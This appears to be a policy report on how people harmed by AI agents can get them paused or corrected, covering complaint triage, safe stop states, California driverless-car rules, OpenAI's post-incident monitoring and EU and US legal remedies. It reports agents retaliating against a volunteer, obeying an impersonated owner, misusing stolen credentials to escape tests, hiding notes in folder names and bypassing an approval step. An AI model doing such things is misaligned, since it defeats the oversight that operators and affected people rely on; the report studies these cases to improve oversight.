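| Notice | Anyone can report illegal content by giving its exact location, the reasons and normally a name and email address. The platform confirms receipt and reports its decision. |
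| Statement of reasons | The platform tells the person whose content it restricts what it did, why, whether software was involved and how to appeal. |
| Internal appeal | Either side can appeal free of charge for at least six months. Software alone may not decide the appeal. |
| Outside appeal | Either side can go to a certified independent body, whose decision is not binding. |
| Trusted flaggers | Platforms give priority to notices from organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise and accuracy. |
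| Misuse | After a warning, platforms temporarily stop processing notices from people who often send clearly unfounded ones. |

Small companies are largely exempt from the last four rules.

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People are more likely to appeal bad decisions, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong. Platforms also made 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own rules, so the figure is weak evidence of how reliable outsiders' reports of illegal content are.

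The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* also reviewed five of the outside bodies, which together reported tens of thousands of eligible disputes and decisions. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). When it could examine the content, it disagreed with 52% of the disputed decisions to remove something and 63% of the disputed decisions to leave something up. Platforms evidently make both kinds of mistake, though again these figures cover only decisions that somebody thought worth disputing.

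But the centre could examine the content in only 28% of its decisions. In the rest, the platform had not supplied it, so the centre decided for the user by default. Many users found this frustrating, since platforms don't have to follow the decisions and don't consistently report whether they have. A decision took 65 days on average. If a pause lasted that long and cost $500 a day, *C* would be $32,500, and the threshold for pausing to prevent a $20,000 harm would rise from 2.4% to 62%. A quick review therefore makes it reasonable to pause on weaker evidence.

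### What to ask of the person complaining

The bookkeeper can't easily prove that she has no conviction, and she shouldn't have to. Northgate can look up what its agent sent and where the claim came from. If the source is a news article about another woman with the same name, Northgate can confirm the complaint in minutes.

The bookkeeper can't look at those records herself, a disadvantage that *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) finds is common among people who never chose to use an agent. A complaint form should therefore ask only for what an outsider is likely to have:

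- what the agent did, with a copy or screenshot if there is one;
- roughly when and where it happened, and any reference number;
- what the agent should stop doing;
- when the harm will get worse or become impossible to undo;
- a way to reply, which can be through a relay.

Only the first of these needs to be compulsory. If something is missing, the duty officer should ask one specific question and protect the complainant in the meantime if that takes little effort.

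A frightened person may get the date wrong, contradict themselves or send four angry messages in a row, and anyone can now have a language model write a calm, complete and well-organised complaint. The duty officer therefore can't tell much about whether a complaint is true from how calm or careful it is, but can check whether it fits the records.

### Anonymous and machine-written complaints

An anonymous complaint can be as easy to check as a signed one. If somebody reports that an agent is texting strangers at 2 a.m., the operator can check its records for the texts without knowing who complained. Requiring a name puts off people who fear retaliation, and it doesn't keep out liars. YouTube's list of common abusers includes impersonators who give false names, competitors who attack each other's videos, and people who use copyright claims to bury criticism.

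The complainant's identity matters more when the request concerns a particular person. A rival candidate could pretend to be the bookkeeper and ask Northgate to stop recommending her. Northgate can pause her profile at once, then confirm the request through contact details it already has or through a relay. If nobody confirms the request by the deadline and the records don't support the complaint, Northgate can send out her profile again.

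An operator should not reject a complaint just because software wrote it. Many people will use AI to describe a problem in a language they don't write well. Link-Busters' notices are mostly accurate because it targets a narrow group of pirate libraries. But the number of complaints no longer shows how many people are affected. A thousand messages about the same email might come from a thousand recipients or from one competitor with a script. The operator should group complaints about the same action and check that action once.

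It can limit the damage from a flood of false complaints in a few other ways:

- It investigates a rejected complaint again only if there is new evidence.
- It limits how many automatic restrictions one source can trigger in a day, but a person still reads the rest.
- It gives priority to senders whose earlier complaints have been accurate, as with trusted flaggers.
- It warns people who repeatedly send clearly false complaints, then stops acting on theirs automatically for a while.

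The last measure should not apply to honest mistakes, which YouTube counts separately from abuse. Even a person with a record of false complaints may send a true one, so somebody should still check that person's complaints for signs of serious harm.

### Why an agent should not judge complaints about itself

An agent may dismiss a complaint to protect its task, or retaliate as MJ Rathbun did. It can also give in far too easily. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents fail. The agents had email accounts, memory and access to a chat server. One agent, Ash, published a post that named six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained, Ash apologised and offered to remove the name.

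That would have been a reasonable remedy, but the researcher deliberately kept rejecting Ash's offers and demanding more. Ash deleted the researchers' names and other details from its memory files, showed what it had removed, and agreed to leave the server. It then refused to help people who weren't involved in the dispute. After more than an hour, its owner told it to stay, and it agreed immediately. The complaint was genuine, but the agent couldn't tell when it had done enough.

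In another of the tests, a researcher changed their display name to match the owner's and contacted Ash in a new private channel. Ash accepted the false identity and deleted its own files on request. The tests suggest that an agent that rules on complaints gives strangers a way to control it. They don't show how often such failures would happen in normal use, because the researchers were trying to cause them and newer models may resist better.

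The duty officer should also get evidence from records the agent can't edit, such as the email provider's log. Perez warns that a capable system may corrupt the evidence people need to decide whether to stop it. A separate AI system could safely translate complaints, group duplicates and find relevant log entries. A human should decide whether to reject a complaint or keep the agent paused, since Shokin's case shows that automatic processing can mishandle both the claim and the reply.

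### Choosing a proportionate response

Pausing the whole agent is seldom the only option. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in public spaces, sets out four levels of challenge. Residents could ask for a correction, contest a particular output, request a pause while someone reviews an improper use, or trigger a review that might end with the system's removal. An operator can use a similar scale for urgent complaints. With invented costs for the bookkeeper's case, the thresholds for preventing a $20,000 harm would be:

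| Response | Cost if the complaint is false | Pause if the chance it is true exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt one person: send nothing about the bookkeeper | $5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Restrict one action: send no claims about criminal records | $100 | 1 in 200 |
| Pause the agent: send no profiles at all | $500 | 1 in 41 |

Northgate can exempt the bookkeeper almost as soon as she asks. After that, a broader measure is justified only if it is expected to prevent enough harm to other people to outweigh its cost. Suppose that, if her complaint is true, the same fault would do another $2,000 of harm to other candidates. Pausing the agent would then be worthwhile only if there is at least a 20% chance that she is right. Restricting its claims about criminal records would prevent the same harm and be worthwhile at about 5%. The restriction is therefore the better choice unless the agent seems to be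 inventing other things too.

The person who reports a danger doesn't need the power to stop everything. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. Similarly, the bookkeeper could trigger her own exemption, and the duty officer would decide on anything broader.

Every measure needs a deadline for human review. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people accept decisions when they can get an impartial second look within a set time, with an explanation and a remedy. Northgate has an interest in the outcome, so the second look should come from someone else. Its contact notice names its email provider, Postway, as the fallback, and Postway could handle the case like this:

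| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Northgate has not answered within two hours, so the bookkeeper writes to Postway |
| 12:10 | Postway holds any email that mentions her, and tells both sides what it is holding, why, and when the review will take place |
| By 3:00 | Northgate can reply with its records or propose a narrower measure; Postway withholds any details about the bookkeeper that Northgate doesn't need |
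| By 4:00 | The bookkeeper can answer Northgate's reply |
| By 6:00 | A person at Postway who did not impose the hold decides whether to lift, change or extend it, and gives reasons |

If Northgate doesn't reply, the hold should continue, because otherwise Northgate could end it by staying silent. If Postway misses its own deadline, a pause of the whole agent should be narrowed to an exemption for the bookkeeper, so that Northgate can get back to work and the bookkeeper stays protected.

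## Changing what the agent does and checking that it changed

A decision to hold the bookkeeper's profile protects her only if it stops everything that might send the profile out. Suppose Northgate's duty officer switches the agent off at noon. The afternoon's emails may already be queued at Postway for delivery at 2 p.m. A second agent that writes follow-up letters may have its own copy of the profile, and the employers who received it that morning still have it. The officer needs to know which messages and copies remain after each way of stopping an agent.

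| Measure | Who can take it | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Block one target, such as a name or an address | Operator or platform | The agent's other work, and any other agent that doesn't check the same list |
| Withdraw a permission or a credential, such as a password | Operator, or the service that issued it | Other credentials, and any accounts the agent created while it had this one |
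| Pause the agent | Operator; a vendor can suspend the account's use of its model | Messages already queued, and scheduled tasks that may start the agent again |
| Roll back what it did | Operator or platform | The agent, which can do the same thing again, and copies other people have made |
| Shut the agent down | Operator, or the company whose server it runs on | Copies on other machines, other agents with the same instructions, and everything already published |

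Withdrawing a credential may not end the access an agent gained with it. In late June 2026, some of the agents in OpenAI's security tests obtained administrator credentials for a server that supplied them with software, and used those credentials to create new user accounts. Cancelling the stolen credentials would have left those accounts open. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and preserved its storage so investigators could still see what the agents had done. Northgate should likewise save its agent's records before deleting anything.

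Copies are also easy to miss. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for an agent running for one user, with its own memory and tools. A vendor can stop Northgate's instance without affecting anyone else who uses the same model, but Northgate may be running five instances with identical instructions. Someone has to keep a list, because searching for copies during an emergency is slow and unreliable. OpenAI found one copy of the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion six days after shutting down the rest.

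A rollback undoes an action. Chan and colleagues point out that rollbacks are useful even if few other companies adopt them, whereas an agent ID helps only if other people can recognise it. Northgate can delete a profile from its own database in seconds, but it must send a correction for an email that employers have already read.

The officer should stop new messages, then cancel the queued ones, then look for copies, and only then work on repairs. Otherwise, the agent may repeat the harm while somebody is writing the corrections.

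### Stopping without doing more harm

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can be worse than letting it finish. An agent moving a clinic's appointments to a new calendar, for example, may have deleted an old entry but not yet written the new one. Engineers of driverless cars plan for this problem with a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that a car should reach when it can't safely continue. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies that want to deploy such cars in the state to describe in advance how the cars will reach this condition. The description must cover hardware, software and network failures, as well as staff responsibilities. Where practicable, the car should move a safe distance out of the traffic lanes.

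A planned stop can itself cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that the car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car was pulling over in response. Pulling over is usually appropriate after a crash, but the car did so using the same faulty information about its surroundings.

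On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights, and cars run by Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo explained that its cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before crossing a dark junction, and that so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Stopping for confirmation is sensible for a single car, but the streets fill up when a whole fleet does it.

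An operator can define a safe state for a software agent in the same way, before deploying it:

| The agent's task | Harm if someone cuts it off | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Sends profiles to employers | A candidate misses an interview invitation | Sends nothing, and forwards incoming mail to a person |
| Arranges insulin deliveries | Patients run out | Completes confirmed deliveries, takes no new orders, and gives a pharmacist the list |
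| Moves appointments between calendars | An appointment disappears | Completes or reverses the current move, then leaves both calendars readable |
| Trades shares | A half-finished trade loses money as prices move | Cancels open orders and starts no new trades |

It is safer if the agent doesn't have to carry out these steps itself, given what happened with the Cruise car. Ordinary software could hold the list of confirmed insulin deliveries and complete them with the agent switched off. The safe state also shouldn't depend on a person answering a question, because the person may be asleep or have a hundred other agents waiting. A good safe state makes a needless pause less harmful, which justifies pausing on weaker evidence.

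The operator has to decide who can stop the agent. In 2023, activists immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Any passer-by could do this without giving a reason or having the stop reviewed afterwards.

### California's rules for driverless cars

California has the most developed civilian rules for making a company change how its machines behave at an outsider's request. They grew out of complaints by San Francisco's public safety officials. In August 2023 Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in a crash that October, the DMV withdrew the company's permit because Cruise had allegedly stopped a video of the incident before the dragging.

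The state legislature passed a law on emergency access in 2024, but the DMV was still revising its detailed rules when the blackout happened, and adopted them on 28 April 2026. On the night of the blackout, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally, which most people can't do.

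These are the limits in the adopted text, all in force since 1 July 2026:

| What the company must do | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Answer its emergency phone line, at any hour when a car is on a public road | 30 seconds |
| Connect an emergency official standing near a car to remote staff, through the car's voice link | 30 seconds |
| Direct its fleet to leave or avoid an emergency area | 2 minutes after receiving the official's message |
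| Pass a police notice of noncompliance to the DMV | 72 hours after receiving it, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review |

The first three apply to vehicles under 10,001 pounds that can operate without a human ready to take over. Whoever answers must know where the car is and what it is doing, and the company must have staff who can immobilise it, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs. These requirements address most of the failures in the chain of phone calls from Kunduz.

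The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction to its fleet, and the rules set no deadline for the cars to be gone. A company could send the instruction on time while a car still sat in front of a fire engine. The California DMV does say in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that cars inside the area must leave and that a company whose cars violate the restriction may lose part or all of its permit. The limit's wording comes from the 2024 law. According to the DMV's statement of its reasons, commenters objected that the draft rules went further than the law, and the department changed its definition to match.

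A notice of noncompliance is roughly a traffic ticket for a car without a driver. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* describes it as closing a long-standing gap in enforcement. The officer records the alleged violation, the time, the place and the number plate, and notes that the car was driving itself. Unlike a ticket, the notice carries no set penalty. After a traffic stop, only the company has to send the notice to the DMV. It may lose its permit if it sends the notice late, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), but the California State Assembly's paper points out that police have no clear way to check that the company sent it.

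Only an officer who sees the violation can issue a notice, and only emergency officials can clear an area. For anyone else, the nearest thing to a complaint channel is the DMV's power to demand information from a company after a credible report from the public, including one posted online. The DMV can then ask for every incident of the same type, the software version involved, and what the company has done to prevent another. The company has a "reasonable time" to answer, or less if the DMV suspects an imminent hazard.

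### Do companies comply?

There seem to be no published figures on how quickly companies answer the emergency line, how fast their cars leave a closed area, or how many notices police have issued, but the early signs are poor. On 4 July, three days after the limits took effect, dozens of Waymo cars stopped in traffic lanes after San Francisco's fireworks and had to be towed, according to the law firm Witherite Law. That month the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, complained publicly of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Neither account shows whether anyone phoned the line that night or how long they waited.

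Parking tickets are the closest thing to compliance data. Waymo received 589 in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025, and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026, according to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026). The fleet grew quickly over the same period, so tickets per car may not have risen. The fines since the start of 2025 averaged about $115, which a company can easily pay without changing how its cars park.

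Companies must also now send the DMV quarterly reports on every car that got stuck in a traffic lane, including how long it stayed there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Previously, the department learned of such cases from social media and the news. If the DMV publishes the reports, they would be much better evidence than parking tickets.

### Stopping an action and correcting its cause

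Waymo's trouble with roadworks shows how a stop can succeed and a correction fail.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Waymo pauses freeway rides after its cars drive into construction zones |
| June | It files a recall report with the federal regulator |
| Late July | It prepares to resume after updating its software |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame |
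| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic |
| 11 November | The DMV bans Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |

ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure* reported that the recall covered more than 3,800 cars and followed at least 13 entries into construction zones. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, said the update was meant to improve how the cars handle roadworks and emergency closures. The pause worked because cars that stay off the freeway can't drive into freeway construction zones. The November incidents suggest that the update didn't fix the underlying fault, or fixed only some versions of it. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo called the episodes largely isolated and said that nobody was hurt on Highway 101.

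The DMV could respond more precisely than it had in 2023. It barred Waymo from freeways but left city streets open, and Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states too. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes to get the restriction lifted. Waymo can also ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the ban stays in force in the meantime.

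OpenAI had a similar failure in a much shorter time. After taking its compromised server offline on 5 July, it rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential the agents had misused and blocked the paths they had exploited. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day the agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. The agents had also been leaving each other notes in files on the old server, and some of the newer ones had trained during that time. They began putting notes in folder names instead. OpenAI had closed one route out, but the agents still had impossible or very difficult tasks and a strong habit of looking for ways around obstacles.

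In the bookkeeper's case, exempting her stops the harm to her. If the agent matched her to a news article by name alone, then everyone who shares a name with a convicted person is still at risk, and most of them won't find out why an employer turned them down. To correct the cause, Northgate could:

1. Work out which step produced the false claim, using the logs from that morning.
2. Change that step, for instance by requiring a matching date of birth or address before the agent links anyone to a conviction.
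3. Search old profiles for claims that came from the same step, and send corrections for the ones that fail the new check.
4. Run the agent on made-up candidates who share names with people in the news, and see whether it still confuses them.
5. Keep the restriction on claims about criminal records until the agent passes.

Rewriting the agent's instructions is quicker and sometimes enough. MJ Rathbun's operator tried the quickest version, telling the agent to act more professionally without finding out why it had attacked anyone. An operator who rewrites the instructions should still run the fourth step, because an instruction that looks clear to its author may have little effect on the agent's behavior.

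### OpenAI's commitments after July 2026

In its report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI set out how it intends to stop its own agents faster. Other AI models will read the agents' written reasoning and actions and raise an alert when they see signs of trouble, such as an attempt to get around a security control. The response is meant to depend on severity:

| Situation | OpenAI's commitment | Status |
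|---|---|---|
| The monitors find something concerning | Notify security and research staff, with a goal of 30 minutes | In use, and expanding |
| The alert is among the most severe | Page staff at any hour; they can end the experiment | In use |
| Staff can't rule the alert out as false within 30 minutes | They are expected to pause the activity | In use |
| Staff don't respond to the page | Software ends the test after "a short period of time" | In development |
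| Staff need to stop many agents at once | Halt them by workload, type of agent or type of task | In development |

The most important change is the rule on alerts that staff can't rule out. Under it, the on-call staff who let a test continue on 27 June would have had to show that the alert was false or pause the test. Automatic shutdown would also stop the agent if nobody responded to an alert. OpenAI says the monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it is easier to design an alarm for an incident that has already happened.

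The time limits are goals and expectations, and OpenAI hasn't said how long "a short period" will be. If staff used both full half-hours, an agent could run for another hour after the monitors flagged it. These measures apply to OpenAI's own training runs, tests and internal coding agents, so they wouldn't help someone harassed by a customer's agent.

An outsider's complaint can't directly trigger any of this. The escalation protocol starts with automated monitoring or an employee who notices something, and it mentions outsiders only as people OpenAI may need to notify. A complaint would have to reach an employee who recognised what it was about and raised the alarm, which nobody at OpenAI did when news of the Hugging Face intrusion came out. Adding "a credible report from outside the company" to the list of triggers would be a small change that would put such reports under the same 30-minute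 rule.

### Testing the whole chain

A company can have a duty officer, a safe state and a written protocol, and still take hours to stop an agent. The simplest way for a regulator or auditor to check for this is to send a complaint without warning and see how the company responds. They need to know the right response in advance, so the complaint has to concern something they arranged. It should arrive at night and in a second language, because a channel that works in English on a weekday morning may fail at other times or in other languages.

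Suppose that an auditor tests the parcel company from the earlier example. One director, who tells nobody else, helps the auditor link ten phone numbers to a parcel that doesn't exist. The company's agent starts texting delivery updates to all ten every five minutes. None of the numbers' holders has ordered anything, so the right response is to stop the texts and find out how the numbers got onto the list. On Sunday night the auditor complains in Spanish about one of them. The times here are invented:

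| Time (a.m.) | What happens | Minutes since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10 | The auditor sends the complaint | 0 |
| 2:11 | An automatic reply arrives in English, with no name on it | 1 |
| 2:14 | A night clerk logs the complaint under his own name and sends it out for translation | 4 |
| 3:32 | The translation comes back | 82 |
| 3:35 | The duty officer reads it | 85 |
| 3:40 | The agent stops texting that number | 90 |
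| 3:58 | The officer replies in Spanish and explains what she did | 108 |

The time to acknowledgement is 4 minutes, not counting the automatic reply, which doesn't show that anyone received the complaint. It took 85 minutes to reach a person with authority, 90 to change the agent's behaviour and 108 to get a reply. The auditor gets the 90-minute figure from the phones and the text provider's log because the company might instead record when the officer gave the order, which is also what California's two-minute rule measures.

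Translation caused most of the delay, taking 78 of the 90 minutes. If the clerk had used a translation program and sent the result straight to the officer, the agent would have stopped after about 13 minutes. In a real fault that sent 30 wrong texts a minute, this would have cut the number sent after the complaint from 2,700 to 390.

The other nine phone numbers are used to test whether the company corrected the cause. After replying, the officer traces the mistake to the false parcel and removes it from the customer list, and seven of the nine stop receiving texts. The other two still receive them, and the company learns that a second agent is working from an older copy of the list. The share of recurrences is therefore two in nine, or 22%.

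For genuine complaints, the company can count how many of the faults it marked as fixed recur. The count will be too low because most people who receive a stray text never complain. The company also has to keep counting for long enough. Waymo's cars entered the closed section of Highway 101 about three months after the company had prepared to return to the freeways, so if that was the first relapse, a 30-day check would have missed it.

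One drill doesn't prove much. A company that mishandles one complaint in five would pass a single drill 80% of the time, but it would pass twelve in a row only about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). The auditor should vary the sender, the language and the hour so that staff can't recognise a test, and should report the slowest result along with the typical one.

Some of the test complaints should be false. If the auditor complains about a text that the agent never sent, the officer should check the records, leave the agent running and explain why. Otherwise a company could do well in every drill by shutting its agent down whenever anyone complained.

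## What the law lets a harmed person demand

The parcel company chose to let an auditor test it. Other operators can ignore a complaint unless a law makes them answer. Neither EU nor US law gives affected third parties a general right to a decision about an AI agent within hours. Both offer narrower legal tools, most of them older than AI agents.

| What it gives | Legal tool | Who can use it | Against whom | How fast |
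|---|---|---|---|---|
| A route to report | Complaint under the EU AI Act | Anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act | Companies the Act covers, through a national authority | No deadline |
| A route to report | California's portal for critical safety incidents | Anyone | Developers of the largest models, through the state | No deadline for the state to act |
| An explanation | EU AI Act | People seriously affected by certain high-risk decisions | The organisation that used the system | Probably not before 2 December 2027 |
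| A human review | EU data protection law | People subject to a significant decision made by software alone | The organisation that made it | One month, or three in complex cases |
| An order to stop | US court injunction | Anyone with a legal claim | A defendant the court can reach | Days for a temporary order, months or years for a final one |
| Evidence | US subpoena to unmask an operator | Someone who has filed a lawsuit | Platforms, email services and internet providers | Weeks to months |
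| Evidence | EU Product Liability Directive | Injured individuals who have sued | The manufacturer | During the lawsuit |
| Money | Negligence or product liability claim | People with a loss that the law recognises | Operator, developer or manufacturer | Usually years |

The court times are rough estimates, because they vary a great deal between courts and cases.

### European rights to complain and object

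Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let any person or company complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The complainant doesn't have to be a customer. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work. The Act sets no deadline and doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision.

A complaint must also concern a breach of the Act, and many of the strictest duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Recruitment tools have the earlier date. If the bookkeeper lived in the EU, she could complain about Northgate today, but Northgate would not yet have to meet the high-risk rules on accuracy,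 record-keeping and human oversight. The clinic would have a better case against a caller that hid that it was an AI, because the duty to design such systems to disclose that they are AI already applies.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation if a high-risk system contributed to a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Digital Omnibus seems to leave this right in force, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so people probably can't rely on the right until December 2027.

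The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is more useful for now. If software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, that person can normally demand human review, give their side and contest the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be such a decision if others rely on it heavily. The same could apply to Northgate if employers turn down everyone its agent describes as a convicted fraudster. But a hostile blog post or unwanted calls to a clinic aren't decisions in this sense.

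A less familiar right in the GDPR resembles the provisional pause. A person who disputes the accuracy of data about them can require an organisation to stop using the data while it checks them. The bookkeeper could demand this of Northgate without first proving that she has no conviction. Northgate would have to respond without undue delay, but it could take up to a month, and her profile could reach many employers in that time.

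The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but the Court of Justice decided in 2003 that this exemption doesn't cover publishing information about people on the open internet. A European hobbyist whose agent writes about strangers may therefore have to correct or delete what it published, subject to exceptions for free expression, but the person harmed must first find out who the hobbyist is.

### Defective products in the EU

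The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the person presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

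This would help a patient who became ill because a faulty agent failed to order their insulin, but it wouldn't help most of the people in the earlier examples. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data that they don't use professionally. The directive doesn't cover a damaged reputation or a lost job offer. It also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may leave out some of the software hobbyists use to run agents.

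The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped victims get evidence in fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Negligence and agency law

In the United States, most people harmed by an agent would have to rely on negligence law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises that state's general rule as making everyone responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". A claimant must show that the operator owed them a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this failure caused a loss the law recognises. The last requirement excludes many claims, because courts often refuse compensation for financial losses when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

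Under agency law, an employer must pay for harm that an employee negligently does at work, even if the employer was careful. This rule doesn't cover AI agents, because an agent in the legal sense has to be a person, and the standard American summary of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. The victim therefore has to show that the operator was careless. To show how much this distinction matters, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that reports on the Hugging Face intrusion would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

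California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that somebody else was partly to blame.

Foreseeability is the hardest of these issues. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), examines it closely and reports discussions IMDA convened among more than 20 members of the country's legal community. Most of the group thought existing law could deal with many cases, though claimants would struggle to get proof. One member described an agent that had fixed a bug but needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval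 step and released the fix.

The company could hardly have predicted that particular workaround, but courts generally require only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it came about. Someone who deploys a trading agent can foresee that it might lose other people's money, even if they never guessed it would do so by stealing. The operator of MJ Rathbun may not have foreseen an attack on a volunteer, but had given the agent a blog and let it publish without review. Some of the group went further, arguing that everybody now knows agents are unpredictable, so anyone who deploys one has accepted the risk.

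### Court orders to stop an agent or unmask its operator

A US court can order a defendant to stop. In an emergency, a federal judge can do this before the defendant has responded, by issuing a temporary restraining order that normally lasts up to 14 days. The claimant must show that they will probably suffer serious harm that money could not repair. The clinic might meet this standard if patients were failing to get through.

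Someone attacked in a blog post probably would not get a court order against it before trial. American courts rarely order people to stop speaking that early, because the Constitution strongly protects speech. California's Supreme Court decided in 2007 that a judge may prohibit someone from repeating a statement once a trial has established that it is defamatory, but by then most of the audience has read it.

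An order also has to reach somebody who can obey it. If the operator is anonymous, the claimant has to unmask them first:

1. The claimant sues the unknown operator as "John Doe".
2. The claimant asks the court for permission to send the platform a subpoena, a legal demand for information, before the case properly begins.
3. The platform usually tells the account holder, who can ask the court to block the subpoena without revealing their name.
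4. The court decides whether the claim is strong enough. Many courts follow *Dendrite v. Doe*, a New Jersey decision of 2001, which requires the claimant to identify the exact statements, produce evidence for each part of the claim, and show that it outweighs the speaker's right to anonymity.
5. The platform hands over what it has. This is often only an email address and some IP addresses, so the claimant has to repeat the process with the email service or internet provider.

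It is unclear how much protection these tests should give an operator for a post that an agent wrote and the operator never read.

### California's reporting portal and the bills in Congress

Of all the US states, California has the closest thing to a public route for reporting dangerous AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) required the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to let developers and the public report "critical safety incidents" involving the largest AI models. The reporting portal is open, and people can use it confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

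Few complaints about agents would qualify. The law covers:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's internal parameters that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

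Only the last of these can apply when nobody has suffered harm, and outsiders can rarely observe it. The reporter also has to explain why the incident qualifies. State officials "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public, so they don't have to read that explanation. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

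The law contains a small precedent for complaint channels. When developers release a new model of this size, they must publish a way for people to contact them, though they don't have to reply.

Members of Congress have proposed several bills on AI agents, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in September 2026, would give the federal standards agency NIST a year to write standards for running agents securely, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act and a related reporting bill. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) has drafted a bill to create a registry of trusted agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports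 on the AI Agent Accountability Act, and *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports on the draft CLAIM Act.

| Bill | What it would do | What a harmed outsider would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Set standards for inventories of agents and tamper-proof logs, voluntary for most organisations | Better evidence, if the operator follows the standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require leading developers to be able to slow or shut down their models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order it | Nothing directly, since the order is for dangers on a much larger scale |
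| AI Incident Reporting Act | Require leading developers to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days | Nothing directly |
| Warner's AI AGENT Act | Create a federal registry of trusted agents, and make agents show websites that they have authorisation | Perhaps a way to find out who is responsible |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Make operators and developers liable for hacking by their agents | A stronger claim for companies that an agent breaks into |
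| CLAIM Act | Make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care | A claim without having to prove carelessness |

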